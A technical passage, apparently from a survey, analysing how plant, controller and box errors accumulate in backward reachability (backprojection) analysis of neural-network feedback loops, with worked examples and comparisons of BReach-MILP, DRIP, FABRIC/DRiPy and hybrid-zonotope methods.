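Much of this pattern follows from the equations, at least for the first step back. Before refinement, the special ordered set bounds x₁³ to within about ±0.18, which becomes ±0.053 in the velocity equation. The target is 0.1 high, so this error slightly more than doubles its height. But a state can reach the target's x₁ range only if x₁ + 0.3x₂ is at least 0.95, and x₂ is at most 3, so x₁ must be at least 0.05. Over [0.05, 1.1], ten breakpoints reduce the error in the velocity equation to about ±0.0034. That is small compared with the target, so a second pass can remove little more.

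For the same reason, OVERT does better without refinement. The excess at x₁ = −2 determines the width of the special ordered set's bounds, even though no state near there can reach the target in one step. For x₁ between 0.05 and 1.1, evenly spaced OVERT pieces would leave a gap of at most about 0.03 in the velocity equation, compared with 0.107 for the special ordered set.

The second experiment uses a controller with two hidden layers of 5 tanh neurons. The tanh curve has no exact hybrid zonotope, so the team bounded it using OVERT with 7 breakpoints, over-approximating the network as well as the plant. The computed sets again contained all the samples, and the error again stopped falling after one pass. That is easy to explain here, because refinement recomputes only the plant bounds and leaves the error in the tanh bounds unchanged. Each neuron needs 6 binary variables, so the 10 neurons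 need 60, four times as many as the larger ReLU network.

### Whether earlier methods could handle this system

Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no existing method based on set propagation could compute an over-approximated backprojection set for the Duffing system with the ReLU controller. BReach-MILP appears to be a counterexample. The system meets all of its requirements, with a single nonlinear function of one variable, a small ReLU network, known control limits and a bounded operating domain. BReach-MILP would return a box that contains the backprojection set.

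In their own introduction, they credit Rober and colleagues with extending backward analysis to nonlinear plants through OVERT, but object that the resulting sets are boxes and tend to be conservative. Their claim about set propagation could hold if the term excludes methods that find boxes by optimisation, but BReach-MILP does pass a set from each step to the next. The more defensible claim is that the new method preserves the shape of the set, including separate pieces, and handles tanh controllers, which BReach-MILP's exact encoding excludes. The paper does not compare against BReach-MILP on the Duffing system, so it is unknown how much tighter the hybrid zonotopes are in practice or how their computation time compares.

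The closest comparison is in the linear-plant paper, which used a double integrator and a controller with layers of 10 and 5 ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues computed exact sets for five steps in 0.007 seconds, and the MILPs that proved safety took another 0.56 seconds. Two linear-programming algorithms by Rober, Everett and How, run with default settings, produced boxes that touched the starting region, raising a false alarm. Unlike BReach-MILP, those algorithms also relax the network, so the comparison overstates the advantage of hybrid zonotopes over BReach-MILP.

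### Replacing the plant with a trained network

If a ReLU network is used in place of the plant, the plant's dynamics need no bounds, because a hybrid zonotope describes the network exactly. The pendulum test above used this approach. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends it to recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. The paper assumes that one recurrent network approximates the plant and another approximates the controller, and connects the two in a loop.

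The algorithm computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is a starting state in X and xₜ is the state at time t. The backprojection set contains every x₁ that is paired with an xₜ in the target, so the same pairs work for any target. Each step reuses the multipliers that describe the starting state, which avoids expanding the recurrent network into one large ordinary network. Only neurons whose input can change sign need a binary variable.

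The user can also limit the number of binary variables. A neuron with input range [lo, hi] gets the score −lo·hi/2, the area of the triangle that encloses its graph. The algorithm keeps the exact description of the neurons with the highest scores and replaces each of the others with its triangle. For instance, a range of [−1, 4] scores 2 and a range of [−0.1, 4] scores 0.2, so the algorithm would relax the second neuron first. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and a high enough limit makes it exact.

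Zhang and Xu demonstrate the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and a time step of 0.1 seconds. The plant network has 4 memory units and the controller network has 8. In the forward analysis from a small starting set, 9 neurons could change sign by the fifth time step, so a limit of 9 gave the exact sets. They also computed the starting states that lead to a small unsafe region at the fifth time step.

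The backprojection sets are exact only for the loop of trained networks. Zhang and Xu give no bound on the difference between the plant network and the physical plant, so their safety condition does not guarantee that the real carts are safe. Suppose that a real closed loop multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step and a trained network multiplies it by 1.08. For the unsafe target [1, 1.2] and five steps, the network's exact backprojection set is [0.681, 0.817], while the real one is [0.621, 0.745]. A start at 0.65 is classified as safe because it lies outside the network's set, but the real state ends at about 1.05, inside the target.

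A bound on the mismatch between the network and the real system would repair the proof. In this example, the two differ by at most 0.03 for every state in [0, 1.5]. Widening the target by 0.03 on each side before every step back gives [0.561, 0.936] after five steps, which contains the real set but is about three times as wide. The bound has to hold at every state in the region, which a low average error on test data does not guarantee.

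For the carts, the trained network introduces an avoidable approximation, because the plant is linear and its equations could go into a hybrid zonotope exactly, as in the 2023 method. The network's structure may also fit the carts poorly. According to the paper's equations, the plant network receives only the control input and its own hidden state, which starts at zero. The starting positions and velocities could then affect the first step only through the controller, whereas in real carts they also affect the motion directly. Zhang and Xu say that their approach extends readily to nonlinear plant models, which would bring back the plant bounds and therefore a guarantee about the modelled plant.

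Zhang and Xu recommend forward analysis for safety proofs because it starts from a small set of initial states, whereas backward analysis has to cover the whole operating domain. They use backward sets mainly to find unsafe trajectories, by picking an initial state from the computed set and running the closed loop forward. An unknown mismatch between the model and the real system is less of a problem for this use than for a proof, because anyone can replay the trajectory on the real system or an accurate simulator to check for a collision. If the analysis finds no unsafe trajectory, there is nothing to replay, and the real system could still collide.

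## How plant error and controller error combine

When the analysis replaces the plant or the network with bounds, the computed closed loop can reach next states that the real one can't. The computed backprojection set can then include states that don't lead to the target, and the next backward step starts from this oversized set. How fast the excess grows depends on the plant and controller errors, how strongly the plant responds to its input, and how far apart neighbouring states remain after one step of the closed loop.

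### The error in one step

Write f(x) = p(x, π(x)) for the closed loop, and suppose that three limits hold:

- The plant bounds allow only next states within δp of p(x, u).
- The network bounds allow only inputs within δπ of π(x).
- Changing the input by one unit moves the plant's next state by at most L.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is always a valid choice for δp or δπ. Half the gap is enough if the true function lies midway between the bounds.

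For a state x, the relaxed analysis can pick any input u between the network bounds, and then any next state y between the plant bounds at (x, u). The distance from y to p(x, u) is at most δp. The distance from p(x, u) to the true next state p(x, π(x)) is at most L·δπ. Every relaxed next state therefore lies within

η = δp + L·δπ

of the true one.

The computed backprojection set contains x if at least one of its relaxed next states lies in the target, so f(x) must lie within η of the target. To turn this into a distance between starting states, suppose that the closed loop separates states by at least a factor σ:

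|f(x) − f(x′)| ≥ σ·|x − x′| for any two states x and x′.

Let x′ be a state that the closed loop maps to the target point nearest f(x). Then x′ is in the true backprojection set, and the distance from x to x′ is at most η/σ.

The cart from the first section satisfies this bound. Its plant is linear, so δp = 0 and L = 1. The two lines that enclose its controller are 2/3 apart, so η = 2/3. Inside [−1, 1], the closed loop doubles distances, so σ = 2 and the excess is at most 1/3 at each end. The computed set was [−0.8, 0.8] and the true set is [−0.5, 0.5], so the actual excess is 0.3 at each end.

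### Several steps back

Let eₖ be the largest distance from any state in the computed k-step set to the true k-step set. Another step back adds η to this distance and divides the sum by σ:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (eₖ + η)/σ.

Starting from e₀ = 0, this gives

eₖ ≤ η·(σ⁻¹ + σ⁻² + … + σ⁻ᵏ).

For the closed loop f(x) = 0.8x with target [−0.05, 0.05] and η = 0.05, the computed set grows at the formula's maximum rate if the relaxation allows every next state within 0.05 of the true one.

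| Steps back | True half-width | Excess | Computed half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.238 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.360 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.513 | 0.666 |

After five steps the computed set is more than four times as wide as the true one. The error from the first step back contributes 0.153 to the final excess, because each later step stretches it by a factor of 1.25. The error from the last step contributes only 0.063.

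A loop with σ below 1 can pull states together as time runs forward, which is usually the purpose of a stabilising controller. Working backward spreads those states apart again and enlarges any error in the set. If the loop instead spread states by a factor of 1.25 per step, the excess would be only 0.134 after five steps and could never exceed η/(σ − 1) = 0.2. However, the true half-width would shrink to 0.016, so the computed set would be about nine times too wide. For a safety check, the absolute excess usually matters more than this ratio, because the starting region lies at a fixed distance from the obstacle.

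The recursion so far leaves out box error. If drawing a box around each set adds a distance b, it becomes

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (eₖ + η)/σ + b.

For a system with several state variables and the same σ and η, b = 0.02 would add up to 0.16 over five concrete steps, while a symbolic computation would add only the final 0.02. The excess from η would remain. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) makes the same distinction for forward analysis of affine plants, between "shape mismatch error" and "propagation error". Its method reduces the mismatch by adapting the polytopes to the shape of the reachable sets.

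### Where the assumptions fail

The factor σ is the weakest part of the derivation. For the squaring map f(x) = x², the states 1 and −1 have the same next state, so σ = 0 on any domain that contains both, and the formula does not bound the excess. Away from 0, the estimate still works on each branch separately. With the target [0.81, 1.21] and η = 0.03, the computed positive branch begins at √0.78 ≈ 0.883 and the true one at 0.9, an excess of about 0.017. The slope of x² on this branch is at least about 1.77, so the formula gives a bound of 0.03/1.77, which is also about 0.017.

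Near 0 the slope vanishes and the excess is much larger. For the target [0, 0.01], the true backprojection set is [−0.1, 0.1]. With η = 0.03, the computed set contains every x with x² ≤ 0.04, so its half-width is 0.2, twice the true value. Tighter bounds also help less here. If the target is the single point 0, the computed half-width is √η, so cutting η to a quarter only halves the excess.

If a controller sends every state in a region to the same next state, a small change in the error can decide whether the analysis certifies the whole region or none of it. Suppose the cart's controller outputs −x on [−1, 1], so that every start in that interval moves to 0 in one step. If the obstacle is [0.04, 0.1], none of these starts hits it. With η = 0.03 the computed set contains none of them either, but with η = 0.05 it contains all of them.

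The derivation also assumes that some state x′ in the domain reaches the nearest target point. If f(x) = 0.8x on the domain [0, 1] and the target is [−0.1, −0.01], no state in the domain reaches the target. The true set is then empty, so "within η/σ of the true set" has no meaning, but with η = 0.05 the computed set is [0, 0.05].

With several state variables, the bound also depends on how we measure distance. The 45-degree rotation from the section on mixed-integer programming preserves straight-line distance, so σ = 1. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the rotation can shrink it by a factor of √2, so σ is about 0.71. For an error of η in each coordinate, the formula gives valid bounds on the excess after eight steps of about 11η with straight-line distance and about 51η with the coordinate measure.

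Because δp, δπ and L must hold over the whole relaxation domain, loose bounds in one small region determine η for every state, even where tighter bounds would hold. The formula is therefore better for showing which quantities matter than for predicting the size of a particular set.

### In a product, each error scales the other

The sum δp + L·δπ treats L and δp as constants. In a product they depend on the other factor. Suppose that the bounds on the robot's speed v are off by a and the bounds on cos θ are off by b. The error in the product is

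(v + a)(cos θ + b) − v·cos θ = a·cos θ + b·v + a·b.

The combined error is the speed error times the cosine, plus the cosine error times the speed, plus the product of the two errors. Suppose the speed error is a = 0.1 and the cosine error is b = 0.05. For a robot moving at speed 0.2 with a heading of 60 degrees, the combined error is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.065. The one-step formula gives 0.15 because it has to use the largest speed and the largest cosine in the domain, both 1.

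A loose network bound also enlarges the plant error when the dynamics multiply the network's output by a nonlinear term. For a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, a cosine error of 0.05 causes a velocity error of 1 metre per second. If the network bounds allow speeds up to 25 metres per second, the same cosine error can cause a velocity error of 1.25 metres per second. Tightening the speed bound reduces both the controller error and the plant error, even if the bounds on the cosine stay the same.

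In the Duffing oscillator, the input enters the velocity equation with a constant factor of 0.3, so L = 0.3 everywhere and the two errors add.

### Separate bounds lose the link between input and state

A controller chooses the plant's input based on the state it observes. An analysis loses this link if it computes the network's range of outputs over a region and lets the plant receive any input in that range. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, observe that this essentially treats the controller as an adversary. The approach is fast and works for many kinds of network and plant, but it misses how the controller corrects the state. They give NNV as an example of a tool that takes this approach.

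The cart plant x + u with the controller π(x) = −0.2x on [−1, 1] illustrates the effect. The closed loop is 0.8x, so the states that reach the target [−0.05, 0.05] in one step form an interval of half-width 0.0625. If the analysis keeps only the controller's output range [−0.2, 0.2], the computed half-width is 0.25. If it encloses the controller between the lines −0.2x − 0.01 and −0.2x + 0.01, the half-width is 0.075, because the lines preserve most of the dependence of u on x.

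Jafarpour and colleagues compare two ways of combining bounds in forward analysis of continuous-time loops. One substitutes interval bounds on the network into interval bounds on the plant. The other, called interaction-based, uses linear bounds on the network and bounds on the plant's derivatives to combine the linear effects of state and input before taking intervals, which captures all first-order interactions. They tested their framework on systems with up to 200 state variables, but their experiments don't include backprojection sets.

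Linear bounds lose some interactions between the plant and the controller. Let the plant be x + x² + u and let a network with smooth activation functions compute π(x) = −0.2x − x². The network's −x² term cancels the plant's x² term, so the closed loop is again 0.8x. Control engineers design such cancellations deliberately, a technique called feedback linearisation. The table gives the computed set for the target [−0.05, 0.05] when the plant's x² and the network's −x² are each bounded with chords and midpoint tangents on [−1, 0] and [0, 1].

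| Plant | Network | Computed set | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | [−0.063, 0.063] | 0.125 |
| Bounded | Exact | [−0.345, 0.186] | 0.531 |
| Exact | Bounded | [−0.186, 0.345] | 0.531 |
| Bounded | Bounded | [−0.375, 0.375] | 0.750 |

Each error alone adds 0.41 to the length, but both together add 0.625 instead of 0.81 because both gaps depend on the same x. Where the chord lies far above the curve, the tangent lies close below it, so the combined error is always between −0.25 and 0.25. The one-step formula doesn't account for this dependence. It adds the two error bounds to get η = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which gives a half-width of 0.69.

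Even the set in the last row is six times too long, because the analysis bounds the plant and the network separately. A bound on the whole closed loop would be exact, because the curves cancel before any relaxation. Encoding the network exactly wouldn't remove all of the error, since the analysis would still bound the plant's x² without the term that cancels it.

The same loss can occur inside the plant's formula. Jafarpour and colleagues plot interval bounds on (x₁ + x₂)² over the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], written either as one square or as x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the first form and [−2, 4] for the second, although the two are equal. The second interval is wider because interval arithmetic bounds each of the three terms separately, as if x₁ and x₂ could take different values in each.

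### Larger sets make both bounds looser

So far we have assumed that η is the same at every step. In practice, it depends on the relaxation domain, which must contain the set being computed. As the set grows, the domain must grow too, which loosens both the plant bounds and the network bounds if the number of pieces is fixed. The next set then grows faster.

The loop with cancelling curves shows how this can run away. Suppose that an algorithm has shrunk the domain as far as it can, to the computed set [−w, w] itself, and bounds each curve with two pieces. Each piece has length w, and the combined error is w²/4 in either direction. If the set one step later has half-width v, then w satisfies

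0.8w = v + w²/4.

With four pieces per curve, the last term becomes w²/16. Starting from the target half-width 0.05 on the domain [−1, 1], the sets grow as follows.

| Steps back | True half-width | Two pieces per curve | Four pieces per curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.183 | 0.159 |
| 7 | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.258 |
| 9 | 0.373 | 0.906 | 0.428 |
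| 10 | 0.466 | 1 (whole domain) | 0.559 |

With two pieces, the excess is 20% after five steps but 143% after nine. At the tenth step the equation has no solution. Every domain the algorithm could try gives a set larger than that domain, so the algorithm returns all of [−1, 1]. Doubling the number of pieces keeps the tenth set within 20% of the true one. With a constant η, the excess stays finite at every step under the earlier recursion, so this sudden failure can't occur.

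The triangle relaxation of a ReLU with input range [−w, w] has a largest error of w/2, which grows in proportion to the range, not with its square as for a smooth curve. If the resulting controller error contributes at most 0.2w to η and the plant contributes nothing, the recursion gives 0.8w ≤ v + 0.2w, so each step can enlarge the set by a factor of up to 1/0.6 instead of 1/0.8. After five steps the limit is 0.64, compared with the true 0.15. A controller error that scales with the domain therefore has the same effect as a smaller σ. If the neuron's input range doesn't contain 0, the ReLU is linear on that range and the relaxation adds no error.

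Zhang and Xu describe a similar dependence for their recurrent networks, where the number of neurons that can change sign grows with the sizes of the set and the network and with the number of time steps. Under a fixed limit on binary variables, a larger set therefore requires relaxing more neurons. They advise against relaxing every neuron that can change sign, because even the tightest convex shape around each separate neuron can describe the whole network loosely.

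### One step of the Duffing oscillator

In the Duffing test from the previous section, the special ordered set kept the cubic term within ±0.18 of its chords before refinement, which gives an error of ±0.053 in the next velocity. If the analysis can bound the controller's output only to within ±0.1, or 2% of the input range [0, 5], then with L = 0.3 the controller adds ±0.03 to that error.

The total error is ±0.083, while the target's half-width is only 0.05. The analysis therefore accepts states whose predicted next velocity is between 0.867 and 1.133, although the target range is 0.95 to 1.05. These figures are relative to the chords, which can be off by up to 0.03 in velocity in the part of the domain that can reach the target. A relaxed velocity can therefore be about 0.11 from the true one.

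The position equation is linear and doesn't contain the input, so it has no error. All of the excess comes from the velocity coordinate, but a single η for the whole state wouldn't show that.

How far this moves the edge of the backprojection set depends on the controller's feedback. If the input were constant, then among states that share the same next position, the next velocity would rise by 0.73 to 1.06 per unit of current velocity, depending on position. An error of 0.083 in the next velocity would then move the edge by about 0.08 to 0.11 in current velocity. If the controller reduced its input by 1.5 per unit of velocity, the rate would fall to between 0.28 and 0.61, and the edge would move by about 0.14 to 0.30. Stronger damping improves the real system's behaviour, but it also makes the same error bounds move the edge further.

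Refinement cuts the plant's contribution to about ±0.0034, which makes the controller the larger source of error. If the network bounds stay the same, the total error is ±0.033 and the controller accounts for 90% of it, so tightening the plant bounds further could reduce the total by at most about 10%.

In the tanh experiment by Zhang and colleagues, refinement does not change the network bounds. With seven evenly spaced breakpoints, the gap in the tanh bounds is at most 0.043 on [−2, 2] but at most 0.27 on [−5, 5]. Recomputing the neuron ranges over the smaller set could reduce the error that remained after the first refinement pass.

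### Which errors each method carries

Rober and colleagues identify two sources of error in each of their algorithms. One is the use of boxes, and the other is the relaxed network for linear plants or the bounded plant for nonlinear plants. The table extends their list to the other methods.

| Method | Plant error | Controller error | Box error | Learned-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs with CROWN, linear plant | None | Yes | Yes | None |
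| BReach-MILP, ReLU network | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| FABRIC over-approximations, ReLU network | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Taylor-model algorithm derived above | Yes | Only with linear network bounds | Yes | None |
| Hybrid zonotopes, linear plant, ReLU network | None | None | None | None |
| Hybrid zonotopes, nonlinear plant, ReLU network | Yes | None | None | None |
| Hybrid zonotopes, nonlinear plant, tanh network | Yes | Yes | None | None |
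| Recurrent networks, every neuron exact | None | None | None | Yes |
| Recurrent networks, some neurons relaxed | Possible | Possible | None | Yes |

For ReLU networks with an exact encoding, δπ = 0 and the one-step error reduces to η = δp. The FABRIC entry follows the formulation by Akinwande and colleagues, who encode the network with standard mixed-integer constraints. They also describe the algorithm as over-approximating the controller, which would be true only if an implementation relaxed some of the neurons. In the last row, the relaxed neurons may belong to the plant network, the controller network or both.

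Of the errors in the table, only learned-model error can make the computed set too small, which can cause the analysis to miss a collision. If the mismatch is at most δm, widening the target by δm before each step adds δm to η, and the recursion applies as before. In the previous section's example, where the mismatch is 0.03, the formula gives an excess of 0.12 after five steps, which matches the widened set found there.

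*BernBRS* (2026) computes certified inner and outer backward reachable sets for networks with Bernstein polynomial activations. It mentions learned models of system dynamics as one use of neural networks. A set computed from a learned plant model would need the same allowance for mismatch between the model and the real plant.

### Experiments that come close to separating the errors

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to separate plant error from controller error on the same nonlinear loop. The two Duffing tests by Zhang and colleagues come closest. The test with a ReLU controller has only plant error, while the test with a tanh controller has both. Both tests use the same plant, target and domain, and both networks learned the same control policy. But the networks have different sizes and activation functions, so they compute different controls and have different true backprojection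 sets. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't measure the controller error.

For the double integrator, a linear plant, the error that remained with a 100 by 100 grid is roughly the box error alone, because the bounds on the network are very tight on such small cells. Rober and colleagues reached the same error in 2 seconds with guided partitioning, which splits the regions that cause the most excess, whereas a uniform 12 by 12 grid had not reached it after 5 seconds.

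Other experiments changed two sources of error at once. In their earlier work on linear plants, Rober and colleagues reduced the final-step error on the double integrator from 21.96 to 2.74 by adding a refinement pass, which raised the computation time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds. The pass relaxes the network over a smaller region, which reduces controller error. It also requires each trajectory to pass through all the later sets on its way to the target, which reduces the error carried over from the boxes. The published comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

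The errors reported in different papers aren't directly comparable, because Rober and colleagues measure the excess area relative to the rectangle around the true set, while Zhang and colleagues measure it relative to the computed set. If the true set were a rectangle, a computed set with four times its area would have an error of 3 by the first measure and 0.75 by the second.

A clean test would fix one plant, one ReLU network and one target, then compute four sets, as in the table for the cancelling curves. The sets would combine an exact or triangle-relaxed network with plant bounds that are either coarse or so fine that their error is negligible. All four would need the same shape representation, so that box error didn't distort the comparison. Changing the neuron budget in Zhang and Xu's method could vary the controller error gradually, but their published example uses a trained network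 in place of the plant. Akinwande and colleagues vary the size of their controllers, but all are ReLU networks with mixed-integer encodings, so the tests provide little information about controller error.

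## Shrinking the region over which the plant is bounded

A larger relaxation domain gives looser bounds on the plant and the network. Domain refinement tightens these bounds by using each computed set as the domain for the next pass, as in the refinement of hybrid zonotopes.

### Why the first domain is too large

BReach-MILP and the linear-plant algorithms take their first domain from the backreachable set, which depends on the inputs the hardware allows rather than those the network outputs. For the cart from the first section, with inputs between −1 and 1, that set is [−2, 2], although under the network's control only carts in [−0.5, 0.5] end up in the obstacle.

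A stronger motor makes the domain even larger. Suppose the motor could deliver any input between −5 and 5, although the controller's output always stays between −1 and 1. The backreachable set grows to [−6, 6]. The tightest lines around the controller on that interval are (2x − 5)/7 and (2x + 5)/7, and they give the over-approximation [−1.33, 1.33]. With the same controller and the weaker motor, it was [−0.8, 0.8].

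The set [−1.33, 1.33] contains the true set, so it can serve as a new domain. The tightest lines bounding the controller on this domain are (6x − 1)/7 and (6x + 1)/7, and they shrink the computed set to [−0.62, 0.62]. The controller is u = x on that interval, so the next bounds are exact and the third pass returns [−0.5, 0.5].

### Refinement for linear plants

Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, built an algorithm on this idea for linear plants. It starts from a box around the backreachable set and repeats three steps:

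1. Run CROWN on the whole closed loop over the current set, treating the linear plant as extra layers of the network.
2. For a target { y : Hy ≤ h }, obtain linear functions of the old state that lie below Hy, so that Mx + n ≤ Hy.
3. Add the inequalities Mx + n ≤ h to those that already describe the current set.

The result is a polytope whose new faces come from the faces of the target. Earlier algorithms kept only a box.

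CROWN normally works over a box, so DRIP needs an extra step to use the polytope as the next domain. Because every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, DRIP adds a first layer that turns corner weights into a state, and CROWN bounds the loop over all valid weights. A variant, DRIP-HPoly, draws a box around the polytope instead. Its bounds are looser, but it doesn't have to list the corners, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

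No pass removes a state that reaches the target. Suppose that the current set contains such a state x. The bounds hold throughout the current set, so Mx + n ≤ Hy ≤ h, and x satisfies the new inequalities. The new set therefore contains x, and the user can stop after any pass and still have a valid over-approximation. This requires the first domain to contain every state that reaches the target, because refinement cannot restore a state that the first domain left out.

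Everett and colleagues tested each part of the algorithm on the double integrator, with a controller of two hidden layers of 5 neurons and a horizon of five steps. Adding the refinement loop to the older box method helped for five passes but not beyond that. With polytopes, five passes gave nearly exact sets for the first three steps back, and using the polytopes as domains also tightened the sets for the last two. Overall, the error at the final step was 371 times lower than with the earlier linear-programming method, and the run time was similar, at about 0.3 seconds.

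For the linear ground robot, splitting the obstacle into four parts and running 15 passes on each produced a one-step set that lay inside the obstacle. This proves that the robot can never enter the obstacle from outside.

Polytopes become more complicated with each step back, because every pass can add as many faces as the current target has. With two state variables and five passes, a polytope can have up to 24 faces after one step, 124 after two and 15,624 after five, though many of these may be redundant. Replacing each polytope with a box would stop the growth but bring back the error that boxes introduce.

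### When refinement stalls

The computed sets can only shrink, but they may stop shrinking before they equal the true set. Everett and colleagues leave the conditions for convergence to future work. A method that represents the sets as boxes stops shrinking them when, for every coordinate, the bounds allow some state at each end of its range to reach the target.

One cause is box error. For the squaring map from the first section, even perfect bounds can't shrink the box [−1.1, 1.1], because both endpoints reach the target.

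The other cause is relaxation error. The loop with cancelling curves from the previous section shows how it depends on the target. With two pieces per curve on the domain [−w, w] and a target of half-width v, one pass gives a half-width of (v + w²/4)/0.8. Repeated passes from w = 1 give these half-widths.

| Pass | Target ±0.05 | Target ±0.5 | Target ±0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.938 | 1 |
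| 2 | 0.106 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.878 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.859 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.064 | 0.852 | 1 |
| True set | 0.063 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

For the smallest target, three passes remove almost all of the excess. For the middle one, refinement stalls at a set 36% wider than the true one. For the largest, the first pass returns the whole domain, and later passes don't change it. With four pieces per curve, the passes would shrink the set for the largest target too, with a limit of 0.8, so adding pieces can help when more passes don't.

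### The FABRIC algorithm for nonlinear plants

DRIP's bounds assume a linear plant. Akinwande and colleagues extended the refinement loop to nonlinear plants by replacing CROWN with polyhedral enclosures and mixed-integer programs. They call this part of FABRIC DRiPy. For one step back, it works as follows:

1. Set the domain D to the operating domain.
2. Encode the network over D with mixed-integer constraints.
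3. Build a polyhedral enclosure over D for each nonlinear function in the plant.
4. Minimise and maximise each coordinate of the old state x, subject to the constraints from steps 2 and 3, x in D, and the next state in the target. The disturbance can take any admissible value.
5. Replace D with the resulting box.
6. Stop if the old box has less than a chosen percentage more volume than the new one, or after a maximum number of passes. Otherwise return to step 2.

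The plant is the Euler step described in the section on Taylor models. Each pass solves two MILPs per state variable, or 12 for a plant with six states. Because the disturbance is a free variable in each MILP, the box contains every state that can reach the target under at least one disturbance.

DRiPy uses the exact network encoding from BReach-MILP and rebuilds it over each smaller D. BReach-MILP bounds the plant only twice, while DRiPy can repeat the loop many times.

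DRiPy needs no limits on the control input because its programs include the network from the first pass. The drawback is that the first and hardest programs contain the network over the whole operating domain, whereas BReach-MILP's first programs leave it out. Akinwande and colleagues credit DRIP with removing the need for control limits. DRIP's published algorithm still uses them to build its first box, although its soundness argument holds for any starting set that contains the true one.

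A second pass tightens the bound in the example from the section on mixed-integer programming. The plant is x² + u, the controller is max(0, 1 − x), the operating domain is [0, 4] and the target is [2, 3]. The first pass, with four pieces, gives [1.333, 1.75]. The second pass uses four pieces over that interval and gives [1.4135, 1.7324], which is only 0.001 wider than the true set. BReach-MILP's result was 0.008 too wide, and it needed the control limits to achieve that.

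For several steps back, the algorithm can use each box as the next target or put all the steps into one program. The single program can lose valid starting states when refinement shrinks D, because the two-step version, as published, requires the starting and intermediate states to lie in the same D. Suppose that the loop adds 1 to the state at each step and the target is [2, 3]. The first pass correctly finds the starting states [0, 1]. If the second pass also requires the intermediate state to lie in [0, 1], it keeps only the start at 0, even though every start in [0, 1] reaches the target in two steps.

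Giving each step its own domain avoids this. Akinwande and colleagues describe a hybrid version that uses the sets from the one-step computations as these domains. They don't say whether the experiments with refinement used separate domains, and the validity of the refined sets depends on this.

### From January to March 2026

An earlier paper by the same group, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, contains the one-step program but no operating domain, refinement loop or multi-step version. It reports no results and lists comparisons with earlier tools as ongoing work.

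The January paper also defines a single backward set, the states that reach the target under every disturbance, and uses it for both goals and obstacles. That definition is wrong for obstacles. If the next state is x + ε, with ε between −0.1 and 0.1, and the obstacle is [1, 1.1], the set is empty because no state hits the obstacle under every disturbance, even though every state in [0.9, 1.2] can hit it. The program already allowed for any disturbance, and the March paper corrected the definition to match by separating the "may" and "must" sets.

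### The evaluation

Akinwande and colleagues tested DRiPy on three systems from the annual verification competition. For each system, they trained three ReLU controllers to imitate a model predictive controller. One had half as many neurons as the competition's network, one had the same number, and one had twice as many.

| System | States | Nonlinear terms | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Time step |
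|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating mass | 4 | One sine | 3 | 50, 100 or 200 | 0.1 s |
| Car | 4 | Speed times the cosine and sine of the heading | 1 | 250, 500 or 1,000 | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | Products of up to three factors | 3 | 32, 64 or 128 | 0.1 s |

The baseline was HyBReach-MILP, the hybrid-symbolic form of BReach-MILP by Rober and colleagues. Both tools computed sets five steps back from an obstacle. Each solver call had a 900-second limit, after which the tools used the bound the solver had proven so far. DRiPy stopped refining after ten passes, or earlier if the box before a pass had less than 1% more volume than the box after it.

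The table gives total times in seconds and the volumes of the computed boxes.

| System, neurons per layer | Baseline time | Baseline volume | One-pass DRiPy time | One-pass DRiPy volume | Refined DRiPy time | Refined DRiPy volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 50 | 1.1 | 0.144 | 1.6 | 0.167 | 5.2 | 0.042 |
| Cart, 100 | 1.1 | 0.139 | 2.6 | 0.157 | 5.2 | 0.041 |
| Cart, 200 | 1.4 | 0.144 | 2.5 | 0.166 | 6.7 | 0.042 |
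| Car, 250 | 5,501 | 1,840 | 61 | 151 | 1,898 | 40 |
| Car, 500 | 4,981 | 1,700 | 55 | 151 | 125 | 42 |
| Car, 1,000 | 4,740 | 1,820 | 101 | 151 | 1,611 | 42 |
| Aircraft, 32 | 1,872 | 373,000 | 78 | 25,700 | 1,166 | 125 |
| Aircraft, 64 | 1,903 | 373,000 | 91 | 25,700 | 1,060 | 125 |
| Aircraft, 128 | 2,257 | 373,000 | 146 | 25,700 | 627 | 125 |

On the cart, the baseline was fastest, and its sets were slightly tighter than those of one-pass DRiPy. Refinement took a few seconds more and made the set about 3.5 times smaller than the baseline's. On the car and the aircraft, one pass was 15 to 91 times faster than the baseline and gave sets 11 to 15 times smaller. Refinement then cut the volume by a factor of almost 4 on the car and about 200 on the aircraft, and still took less total time than the baseline. DRiPy returned a set in all nine cases.

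The refined aircraft set has about 1/3,000 the volume of the baseline set, but in six dimensions that makes it only about 3.8 times narrower per coordinate on average. It is still about eight times as wide per coordinate as the obstacle.

### What the gains rest on

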